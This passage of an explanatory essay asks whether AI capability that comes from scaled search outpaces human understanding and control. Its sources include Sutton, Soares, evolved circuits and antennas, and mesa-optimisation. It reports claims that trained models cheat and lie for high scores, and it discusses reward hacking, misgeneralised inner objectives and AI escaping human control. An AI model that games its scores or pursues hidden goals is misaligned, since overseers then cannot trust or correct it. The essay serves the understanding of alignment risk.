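# The bitter lesson and control: what follows if AI capability keeps coming from search that nobody understands

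## The argument from the bitter lesson to loss of control

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit growing computing power have in the long run beaten systems into which researchers built their own knowledge of a task. The name comes from an essay that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published on his website in March 2019. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Many researchers read the essay as advice on what to work on. Some writers on AI risk also argue that if the strongest systems keep coming from methods that don't require anyone to understand the result, people will go on building systems they cannot control.

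### What Sutton claimed

Sutton (2019) begins *The Bitter Lesson* with the observation that the price of computing has fallen exponentially for decades, yet researchers tend to work as if their computing power will never grow. On a fixed machine, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the programs that can use it pull ahead.

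Sutton sums up the history in four observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders it. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning.

Sutton's evidence comes from computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, for instance, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants that used statistical models and much more computation beat those that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton describes a few striking successes in a paragraph each, but he does not count the cases in which a general method failed. Nor does he treat the pattern as a law. In a September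 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that it need not hold for the next 70 years.

Sutton draws two morals. The first is that researchers should put their effort into search and learning, because these two methods seem to scale without limit. The second is that they should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, because he considers the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He wants researchers to build in only the general methods that can discover such things, and says the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us".

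That last passage is where an argument about control can start, but it is easy to read too much into it. Sutton is advising researchers on what to build into a system. He means the complexity of the outside world, which any capable mind has to reflect. The essay doesn't discuss the separate question of whether people could inspect a finished system and understand what it had learned, and it doesn't mention risk or control.

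### Search, learning, selection and design

Search means trying many candidates and keeping those that score best. A commuter searches when she drives a different route each morning and settles on the fastest, with travel time as the score. Learning means using data or experience to adjust a system's numbers so that its score improves. A home baker learns in this sense when he slightly adjusts the oven temperature and baking time after each loaf, based on how it came out.

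Nearly all current AI runs on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. They usually learn by gradient descent, which changes every weight by a small step in the direction that most reduces the error. Each weight's new value is its old value minus a step size times the slope of the error, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight went up. The process is like a sound engineer trying to remove a hum from loudspeakers using a thousand sliders, each with a readout showing whether moving it up or down would reduce the hum. She nudges all the sliders at once as the readouts indicate, listens, and repeats. She can remove the hum this way without knowing where it came from.

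Selection means keeping what scores well, regardless of why. A gardener who saves seed from her heaviest pumpkins every autumn will have heavier pumpkins after some years, but she can't learn from their weight whether they have thicker flesh or hold more water. Design means choosing each part because you understand what it does, as a carpenter does when he works out the thickness of a shelf from the weight of the books.

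The word "search" also covers two different activities. A chess program that looks ahead searches over moves. People wrote the program, it stays the same from game to game, and its search produces only a move. A search over designs tries out whole systems, or settings of a system's weights, and produces a new system that people then use. Sutton's examples include both. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched over moves, while modern vision networks get their weights from learning. The worry about control applies mainly to search over designs, because nobody has read the system it produces.

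*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes learning as a search through a space of models or hypotheses, and planning as a search through possible futures. If search is central to intelligence, then more computation means more search and so more intelligence, which would explain why the bitter lesson holds. But the report adds that simply giving brute-force search more computation fails in chess and in virtually every other domain beyond toy problems. The gains come from searching more efficiently, with better starting assumptions, rules of thumb, simplified models that shrink the space, and learned estimates of how promising a position is.

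Their growth figures fit the caveat. They estimate that, over roughly the past decade, better hardware has multiplied the computation a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year, rising investment has contributed a further factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms a factor of about 3. These estimates are rough, but better algorithms have contributed at least as much as rising investment. Sutton would not object to this. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said "You need fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation.

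A good deal of human understanding goes into the search. Anyone who has taken a machine learning course can write down the rule for gradient descent. But knowing that rule, or a more efficient one, is not enough to explain the particular weights that training produces.

### The step to control

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, connects the bitter lesson with control in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He writes that AI used to be a science, in that its early researchers wanted a working theory of cognition. They did not get one, and most of their successors instead train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. Soares takes the bitter lesson to suggest that the fastest path to stronger systems will probably continue to reveal little about how they work, though in his view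 it does not show that there is nothing to learn about how they solve problems. He thinks the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI (getting it to pursue what people want it to pursue) are dim without a "science of artificial minds".

Soares does not number his steps. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Frontier capability will keep coming from general methods that scale with computation.
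2. These methods select their products for a score, and making the products needs no understanding of them.
3. Understanding of the products does not arrive by itself at the same pace.
4. Controlling strong systems needs understanding that testing cannot replace.

Conclusion: by default, capability outruns control.

"By default" matters, since the conclusion leaves room for a deliberate effort to change the course of things.

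The premise about where capability comes from projects Sutton's lesson forward, so his warning that the past 70 years may not be a guide to the next applies here too. The premise does not depend on any particular kind of AI. Some writers also think that rival methods would produce systems no easier to understand. If so, the argument would not need this premise.

Training selects for a score almost by definition, but people dispute what that selection produces inside the model. Soares expects powerful AIs to steer towards outcomes that people neither asked for nor trained for. He expects them to pursue "a bunch of correlates of the training signal", much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream rather than a concern for their genes. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training of models on human feedback, gives a different account in the lectures introduced by 80,000 Hours' *One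 of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

The two accounts lead to different predictions. A system whose goal is a high score should behave well wherever it predicts that it is being scored, while a system whose goal is some odd correlate of the score could go wrong wherever the two diverge. On either account, choosing the score is not enough to choose the system's goal.

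Soares relies mostly on analogy to support the claim that understanding lags. He thinks complicated things that work tend to do so for reasons that look horrifying up close. A bureaucracy seems competent until one sees the feuds among its vice-presidents, and software runs smoothly on decades of hacks and coincidences. He expects the inside of a language model, a network trained to predict text, to be a similar mess, though he acknowledges that this is a guess.

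Soares also argues that anyone who works out how an AI system works internally will see where it wastes effort, and so will learn how to make it more capable. He guesses that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment. If so, research on the insides of AI systems would speed up both, and control would still lag behind capability.

A commenter on the post replied with the example of the Wright brothers, who kept improving their gliders, found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong, collected their own data, and solved steering quickly once they had a glider good enough to steer. The commenter also found it odd to say that AI became less scientific just when there was finally some machine intelligence to study. That is a fair objection to any claim that understanding must come first or that it never catches up. But the Wrights could crash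 a glider and build another, and Soares doubts that people will be able to try again after a failure with the strongest AI.

The argument therefore needs the premise that testing cannot replace understanding. Suppose that an AI can do science and engineering by itself and could use that ability to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. According to Soares, no earlier test reproduced this situation. He compares it with making Bob dictator of a country after a trial as mock dictator of a town. Bob's restraint in the town, where the neighbours can still beat him up, is weak evidence about what he will do with an army. Predicting his behaviour as a real dictator from the trial requires a theory of how he thinks, and that theory has to be right the first time. Newton's mechanics had passed many tests, yet it would misdirect a payload sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light.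 The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

He also describes what adequate understanding would look like. Researchers would write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks could do before. They would find strange exploits and failures by reasoning, before anyone stumbled on them. Several teams with these skills would hold competing theories of what happens when the systems grow. This standard is demanding but usable, because an outsider could tell whether anyone had met it.

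The argument depends most on this last premise, and direct evidence for it is the hardest to get because it concerns systems strong enough that a single failure could be final. When a weaker system fails in use, the failure is another test result, though sometimes a very damaging one. Soares himself allows that a modest task may need less, since Newton's mechanics is good enough to put a satellite into orbit.

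### What Sutton thinks of AI risk, and of language models

In 2025, shortly after his Turing Award, Sutton said that AI "doomers" are "out of line" and that their concerns are "overblown", according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he told a conference in Shanghai that September that certain organizations and people who benefit from fear of AI are stoking it.

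Sutton's wider view is closer to the control argument than these remarks suggest. He told Patel that succession from humans to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable, for four reasons: no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He therefore arrives at something like a loss of control without assuming that AI is hard to understand.

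He disagrees with Soares about how much people should mind. He grants that the outcomes could be good or bad, but he questions how much control one species on one planet ought to have over the future, and he finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, a Japanese-language interview, he compares AIs to children, whom parents guide and teach rather than control like machines. When the hosts of the Sequoia Capital podcast asked whether humans would become irrelevant if his work succeeded, he said he did not think so at all.

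Sutton told Patel that people are moving towards designed intelligence, "intelligence that we do understand how it works". This is mostly compatible with the essay's description of minds as "irredeemably complex", because people could understand an agent's core architecture without understanding what the agent learns. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he imagined a core architecture of something like five pages of code. People could design that code in the strict sense, but whatever an agent went on to learn with it would be as complex as the world the agent lived in, and nobody would have designed what it learned.

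Even the short part is some way off by his estimate. *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (金, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he gave a 10 per cent chance that people will understand intelligence at a deep level by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. He has also described a danger from contents that nobody has read, although the potential victim in his example is an AI. He told Patel that a digital mind that copies in what another mind has learned might take in viruses or hidden goals along with the knowledge.

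In the Sequoia Capital conversation, Sutton called large language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They absorb enormous amounts of computation, as the lesson recommends. But they also build in human knowledge, because their training data consists largely of what people have written, and the internet is finite. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he left the company Keen in July 2026 to build AI that learns in real time.

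Sutton's criticism of language models matters more for control than he suggests. His standing complaint is that their weights never change once people are using them. Fixed weights help testers, because the model in use is the same one they tested. The agent he described in the lecture reported by The Tech would keep learning after release and set its own sub-problems, so it would drift from the state the testers had seen. If he is right about where AI goes next, it becomes easier to defend the premise that testing cannot replace understanding.

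### Checking, explaining and predicting

Critics of the control argument make two main replies. One is that trained systems contain real structure, which people can find and inspect. The other is that people can check many products of search without understanding them.

Both replies depend on what "understanding" means, and the word covers several abilities that people often have separately. Suppose a company has trained a spam filter on sorted mail. Checking a product means establishing that it meets a stated requirement, with or without knowing how it works. The company can check the filter by running it on ten thousand new messages and counting the mistakes. Explaining a product means describing the mechanism behind its behavior well enough to say what changing a part would do. An engineer might trace some of the filter's decisions to a group of weights that respond to the word "invoice",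 and correctly say which junk will get through if she sets those weights to zero. Predicting means correctly saying what the product will do in conditions it was never tested in, such as when it receives mail from spammers who have studied the filter.

People can often check that something works without being able to explain it. For example, anyone can confirm that a key opens a door without knowing how the lock works. An explanation does not guarantee accurate predictions either. Meteorologists understand the mechanisms of weather well but still cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next month. People can also extrapolate without an explanation, within limits. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before anyone could explain the tides, but a table for London did not predict the tides in Bristol.

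A check is also only as good as the requirement it tests. "This key opens this door" captures everything the door's owner wants, but nobody has a comparable statement of what people want from a powerful AI. Nor can anyone safely stage the situation that worries Soares most. His argument is therefore compatible with many checks succeeding, but he denies that people can predict how the strongest systems will behave without first explaining them.

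Whether a given product of search supports him depends on what people specified, what the search found that nobody specified, and what people could afterwards check, explain or predict. For the spam filter, people specified the sorted mail, the layout of the network and the count of mistakes. The search found the weights, including the group that responds to "invoice". Afterwards the company could check the error rate in a few minutes and explain some of the decisions with a few weeks' work, but it could predict very little about next year's spammers.

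## Electronic hardware produced by artificial evolution

Artificial evolution searches for designs by a process like breeding. A computer starts with a batch of random designs, scores each one, and makes the next batch from copies of the better ones, combining some of them and adding a few random changes. Engineers have used it since the 1990s to produce circuits and antennas. Two examples are a circuit from 1997 and an antenna from 2006. Nobody designed either in detail, but engineers could rely on the antenna and not on the circuit.

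### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described the circuit in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections software can change. Each cell is meant to work as a logic gate, which takes ones and zeros as inputs and outputs a one or a zero. Thompson used a corner of the chip measuring 10 by 10 cells. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, determined what each cell did and which neighbours it took its inputs from.

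The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock or a few outside components to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people expected the task to be impossible. A cell passes on a signal in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle lasts a thousandth of a second at 1 kHz and a ten-thousandth at 10 kHz. If a cell took one second, the circuit would have to distinguish a cycle of about five and a half hours from one of more than two days.

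The search began with 50 random bit strings. A desktop computer loaded each string onto the real chip and played ten half-second bursts of tone, five of each tone in random order, so a test took about five seconds. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutated bits each. Over 5,000 generations, this makes 250,000 tests, which would take about two weeks. Thompson reports that the run took two to three weeks, during which he worked on something else.

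There are 2 to the power 1,800 possible strings, a number with 542 digits, so the run tried a vanishingly small share of them. It could succeed only if small improvements led on to further improvements, and that depended on the score. During each burst a device called an integrator added up the output voltage over time and gave a reading. Thompson combined the ten readings as follows:

score = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the five readings at 1 kHz) − k₂ × (sum of the five readings at 10 kHz) |

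The score is high when the average output differs greatly between the tones. The vertical bars discard the sign of the difference, so a circuit could get the same score by going high for either tone. By generation 2,800, the best circuit had switched from going high for one tone to going high for the other.

The integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so Thompson measured the difference and chose the constants k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973 to cancel it. A useless circuit that simply wires the input to the output should score zero, because it copies both tones and its output is high half the time in each case. But the constants imply that the integrator's reading for this circuit was about 0.7 per cent higher at 1 kHz. With both constants set to 1, that difference gave the wire a positive score, and the search got stuck there because no small change to the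 wire scored better.

An earlier scoring method had failed too. It registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between zero and one, so it gave no credit for partial progress.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that, Thompson writes, would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". After about generation 4,100, the circuit did its job perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

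### Looking for the mechanism

Thompson first removed from the diagram every cell and wire that had no path to the output, which left about half of them. He then used a program to find cells he could "clamp", or fix at a constant zero or one. The program clamped a cell at random, ran a longer version of the test, and left the clamp in place if the score did not drop. For some cells with a tiny influence, he had to watch the oscilloscope himself for several minutes. He found that 32 cells mattered and that he could clamp all the others at once without harming the circuit's performance.

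Some of the 32 cells had no connecting path to the output. Clamping one of them in the top-left corner produced stray pulses or a short delay. Another, at the bottom right, had a function unit whose output was not connected to anything, yet clamping it badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

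Digital designers take care to prevent such effects. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, explain that people manage a complex design by dividing it into modules that interact as little as possible. They often add a clock to keep everything in step, which makes the behaviour easy to analyse. A logic gate is a small, powerful amplifier that design rules normally keep fully on or fully off. Thompson's search had no such rules, and the circuits it produced used the gates as amplifiers.

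Two years later, Thompson and Paul Layzell examined the circuit more thoroughly in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999). They drew it as though its cells were ordinary logic gates and found three parts. When the input went high, every gate in the first two parts settled to a fixed value within 20 billionths of a second. The third part, which produced the output, didn't change either. The output changed only after the input fell, and it reached the right value within 200 billionths of a second. So the circuit responded to how long the input had been high, although nothing in it seemed to be happening during that time.

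They found this hard to believe and tested it in several ways. The chip's power consumption dropped to its idle level while the input was high. Signals they routed from inside the chip to an outside pin showed no activity, and a detector they built to catch very brief pulses found none. They then simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips. Neither version could tell the tones apart, so the original circuit depended on something in its silicon that the logic diagram left out.

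Thompson and Layzell found a further clue in the circuit's ancestry. The first circuit in the run that responded to frequency at all oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor lacked this ability, yet the two had identical logic diagrams.

By the end they could explain most of the circuit. The length of the pulse affects how the first part starts to oscillate after the pulse ends, and the other two parts turn that difference into a steady output. They reproduced this second step in simulation. It depends on exact delays along a few connections, and the unconnected cells lie on or beside those connections and fine-tune the delays. But they could not say how the first part retains information about the pulse's length. They guessed that some stray capacitance, an unintended store of charge, slowly fills or drains while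 the input is high.

Even this incomplete explanation helped predict the circuit's long-term behaviour. Some circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly behave differently, which the five-second tests used in the search could not reveal. Thompson and Layzell knew that each high half-cycle of the input returns all the gates to the same fixed state, which leaves little opportunity for problems to build up. They concluded that long-term misbehaviour was very unlikely.

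### Other temperatures and other chips

During the evolutionary run, the chip's casing had stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C. At that temperature the circuit distinguished the two tones by a wide margin, with a steady output of 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and 0 volts for any frequency below 1.6 kHz. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. In each case, the frequency at which the output switched between high and low shifted, and the output for one of the two tones began to flicker. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on physical properties of the chip that vary with temperature.

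Thompson loaded the final population of circuits onto a different corner of the same chip. The score of the previous best circuit fell by about 7 per cent, though another circuit in the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the search had recovered perfect performance. Thompson and Layzell report that the circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

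In the original paper, Thompson proposed to remedy this by testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on all of them. He was hopeful but did not promise success, because no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions. He and Layzell returned to the problem in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

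The manufacturer then discontinued the chip. Its successors used encrypted configuration files, and this kind of experiment more or less stopped for two decades. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived it on a modern chip whose file format other engineers had worked out. To check how much supposedly identical chips differ, they first designed a simple oscillator by hand and loaded it onto four chips in the same room. The oscillator, a ring of cells that trigger one another in turn, ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz, a spread of about 6 per cent. A clock hides such differences in ordinary digital circuits.

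Whitley and colleagues then evolved an oscillator that had to produce a set number of pulses per second. It gave no measurable output on two other chips and ran at a completely different frequency on a third. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. At 7 °C the chip produced no output for some minutes, until it had warmed up. In both cases the evolved behaviour returned at normal temperature. They were still trying to re-create Thompson's tone circuit when they published, so their work confirms the sensitivity to chip and temperature but does not repeat the original result.

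### Why selection yields properties that nobody intended

These results have a common explanation that doesn't depend on electronics. Selection keeps any mutation that raises the score, whether it works through the logic of the circuit, a stray capacitance, or a quirk of the measuring equipment. Human designers leave stray effects out because they can't calculate with them, but a search does no such calculation, so it can use the stray effects that happen to be useful.

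The evolved oscillator of 2021 achieved a high score without producing an even beat. The score depended only on how many pulses a counter registered in a second, and the counter registered one whenever the voltage rose past 2 volts. The winning circuit held its output high and let it dip at irregular intervals, and each recovery from a dip counted as a pulse. An engineer who asks for an oscillator presumably wants an even beat, but the score did not reward one.

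*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) describes an experiment in which Jon Bird and Layzell also tried to evolve oscillators. One of their circuits turned out to be a radio receiver. A circuit that picks up an oscillating signal can score as well as one that generates it. According to Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), exhaustive tests showed that the antenna was a long track on the circuit board, which was part of the laboratory equipment and had been present in every test. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that even the oscillators that generated their own signal were often impenetrable to later analysis.

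Evolution also selects for robustness only to conditions that vary during testing. If two circuits earn the same score on one chip at 31 °C, but only one of them would work on another chip, the search cannot distinguish between them. If fragile solutions are more common or easier to reach, it will probably find a fragile one first. Thompson's circuit worked over the whole 10-degree range that happened to occur during the run, and began to fail outside it.

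An evolved product sometimes works under conditions nobody tested. Thompson's circuit responded correctly to single pulses, although the evolutionary run had used only continuous tones. People can't tell from the score alone when this will happen, so they need either a wider test or some knowledge of the mechanism.

The same reasoning applies to any method that keeps what scores well, including gradient descent. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI agent gets a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend. The evolved circuits show that a system can do this without anything resembling intelligence.

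### The antenna on NASA's ST5 satellites

NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission in March 2006 to test new technology and study the Earth's magnetosphere. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) describe in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* how they evolved an antenna for the mission while a contractor designed one conventionally.

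The mission's written specification required the antenna to fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide and to weigh less than 165 grams. It had to reflect little of the signal back along the cable at two set frequencies. It also needed a minimum gain (the strength with which an antenna sends and receives in a given direction) at all angles between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical.

In one version of the search, the engineers gave every candidate antenna four identical arms. Each candidate's genotype was a short program that built one arm, using commands such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". A standard radio-wave simulator calculated each antenna's performance. The engineers defined the score as a penalty for reflected signal multiplied by two penalties for weak gain, and the search looked for the lowest score.

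The program also evaluated each antenna several times, adding small random errors to its angles and wire thickness to imitate imperfect manufacture, and used the worst result as its score. The target for gain was slightly higher than the mission required, to allow for errors in the simulation. As a side effect, antennas evolved with these simulated manufacturing errors tended to work over a broader range of frequencies.

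According to a NASA release carried by SpaceNews, computing the first design took about 10 hours. The team then built the antenna and measured it in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves. It met the gain requirements, but the reflected signal was slightly above the limit. Lohn and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and expected the signal to fall within the limit once they corrected the mismatch.

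The contractor had produced a quadrifilar helix, an antenna of four wires wound in a spiral. The helix did not strictly meet the written gain requirement, but the mission's managers were willing to accept it. Lohn and colleagues estimated that designing and building the first prototype took about three person-months for the evolved antenna and five for the helix.

It is less clear how much better the evolved antenna performed. Each satellite carried two antennas. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that, on a mock-up, two helices reached 38 per cent efficiency, a helix with an evolved antenna 80 per cent, and two evolved antennas 93 per cent. But in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) call the first evolved designs "comparable in performance" to the contractor's antenna, while in another article Hornby, Lohn and Linden say that both outperformed it. All of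 these comparisons come from the team that evolved the antennas.

During the first evolved antenna's flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to work at angles between 0 and 40 degrees from the vertical, which the original score had not covered. The existing design could not do this because an antenna with four identical, symmetrically arranged arms sends no signal straight up. The engineers could tell this from the symmetry alone.

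They therefore switched to a single arm without branches, which was also easier to build precisely. They changed the weights in the score and added a penalty for uneven gain around the antenna, because the satellites would spin. About four weeks after the change of orbit, they had a new antenna, and chamber measurements confirmed it met the new requirements. Three copies flew from 22 March to 30 June 2006, and Linden and colleagues report that the spacecraft worked throughout the mission.

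### Why the antenna could be trusted and the circuit could not

Like the circuit, the antenna had no designer, and nobody chose any bend in its wire for the effect it would have. Lohn and colleagues describe the antenna's shape as organic-looking and doubt that an expert would have produced it.

But engineers have a good theory of how wires send and receive radio waves. A simulator can calculate the gain of any shape in every direction, and measurements in a test chamber can confirm the result. Engineers could therefore predict what the antenna would do without knowing why the search had produced that shape. They had no comparable calculation for the circuit. Thompson says that designing it on paper would have required equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon, and the simulation he and Layzell tried did not reproduce its behaviour.

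The simulator also limited the antenna search to exploiting effects it included or errors it contained, and measuring a real antenna would expose those errors. Thompson's search ran on a physical chip, so it could exploit any property of the chip or the room around it. He did this deliberately to see what the silicon could do without the usual restrictions. The resulting circuit was very small, but it worked reliably only under the conditions in which it had evolved.

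The requirements also differed. Gain, reflected signal, size and weight covered nearly everything NASA wanted from the antenna, and the engineers knew in advance the frequencies and angles at which the satellites would use it. When the angles changed, someone noticed and rewrote the score. Thompson's score measured how well a circuit could tell two tones apart on one part of one chip, and his search found a circuit that could do it. A manufacturer would have needed the circuit to work on every chip of that model, in summer and winter.

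The antenna therefore counts against any general claim that people must understand a product of search before they can rely on it. Its engineers needed a theory of radio waves and a test that covered the conditions of use, but they didn't need to be able to explain the design. The neural networks behind current AI differ from both the antenna and Thompson's circuit. They run on ordinary digital chips, so moving one to another machine should matter far less than it did for the circuit. But people use them in situations that vary much more than the angles between a satellite and the ground, and nobody has a theory that predicts a network's behaviour from its weights as reliably as a simulator predicts an antenna's gain from its shape.

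## Natural selection and what humans want

The engineers who evolved the circuit and the antenna borrowed their method from natural selection, in which nobody sets a score. Organisms differ, pass on many of their differences, and leave different numbers of descendants. Over billions of years, this crude search produced human intelligence, among other things. Biologists measure success in it by inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves to later generations through its own offspring and the relatives it helps.

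Hardly anyone cares how many copies of their genes they pass on. Writers who expect AI to escape human control cite this case more than any other, because natural selection, a search that kept whatever reproduced well, produced minds that pursue other things.

### Ice cream and contraception

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares points out that people developed a large and fussy set of tastes rather than a preference for whatever food they think will serve their genes. These tastes have conditions, such as liking ice cream when it is frozen but not when it has melted.

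Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, explains where such tastes come from in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, on the site Read the Sequences. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and a liking for them led people to the food they most needed. Calories are now plentiful enough in rich countries to do harm, but taste buds have not changed, and a scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything a hunter-gatherer could find. Yudkowsky argues that organisms act on the adaptations they inherited rather than working out what would maximise their fitness.

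His other example is contraception. In another essay on Read the Sequences, he writes that the brain makes sex pleasurable whether or not it can lead to a child, and that people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms. This is the better example for the argument about AI, because someone who takes the pill knows how reproduction works and uses that knowledge to prevent it, while someone who eats too much ice cream may simply be weak-willed or badly informed. Human intelligence kept working in a world very unlike the one that shaped it, and people used it for their own ends.

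What humans want partly overlaps with what natural selection favors, since many people want children and will give up a great deal for the ones they have. But they want the children themselves rather than the spread of their genes, and few men would pay to father as many children as possible through sperm banks.

Soares and Yudkowsky returned to this comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). They describe modern AI as "grown", not "crafted", because nobody writes the code that produces its behaviour (see also Prometheus Root, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). This describes a network's weights well, but it leaves out the training code, the data and the score, which people do choose, whereas nobody made comparable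 choices for the human genome.

### Searches that produce searchers

Natural selection indirectly shapes what people want. It acts on genomes over generations, and a genome builds a brain with reward circuits that respond to things such as sugar, warmth and company. The person then learns over a lifetime to want particular things, such as ice cream, as those circuits reward some experiences and not others.

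Many writers on AI risk describe such cases in terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. Whether a system is an optimiser doesn't depend on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything, although its designer did.

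Training is an optimiser in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser, and they call the score that programmers write for it the base objective. The network that training produces may also run a search, for example over plans. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". Its mesa-objective is whatever it searches for, and nobody writes that objective.

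Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It scores 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things get identical scores. The score doesn't show which goal an agent has, just as Thompson's score didn't show how fragile a circuit was. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent goes to a door and the second skilfully finds its way to a red object instead. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the mesa-objective match the score "inner alignment", and the task of making the score match what the programmers want "outer alignment".

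They also offer a toy model of when training will produce a searcher. It measures optimising work in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the remaining options. Suppose that training can do P bits of work in total and that the network will face N situations, each of which needs a completely different response. A network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits of training to build. The rest of the training goes into ready-made responses, spread over all N situations. Each situation then gets

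(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of work, and the model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this sum largest. Take P = 1,000, and suppose that an inner search worth 10 bits costs 500 to build. With 10 situations, ready-made responses alone supply 100 bits each, while the network with an inner search gets 50 + 10 = 60. With 100 situations the figures are 10 and 5 + 10 = 15, so the searcher now does better. A noughts-and-crosses program can get by on a few fixed rules, but an animal that keeps meeting new predators, foods and rivals gains from working things out on the spot.

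Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications, and they make weaker claims about evolution than some later writers do. They treat evolution as a base optimiser and human brains as mesa-optimisers, but in a footnote they call this "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and warn that it would not survive intense scrutiny. They wrote that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers and that nobody knew whether future ones would. They also doubted that anyone could easily recognise a mesa-optimiser, because researchers could observe little of what happened inside networks and had no precise general definition of an optimiser.

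### Pope's objections

The fullest criticism comes from Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 per cent. In Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he accepts that human wants differ from genetic fitness but denies that this tells anyone much about AI. His reason is that the usual comparison matches up the wrong parts. He would match them like this:

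| What the part does | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activity in the network |

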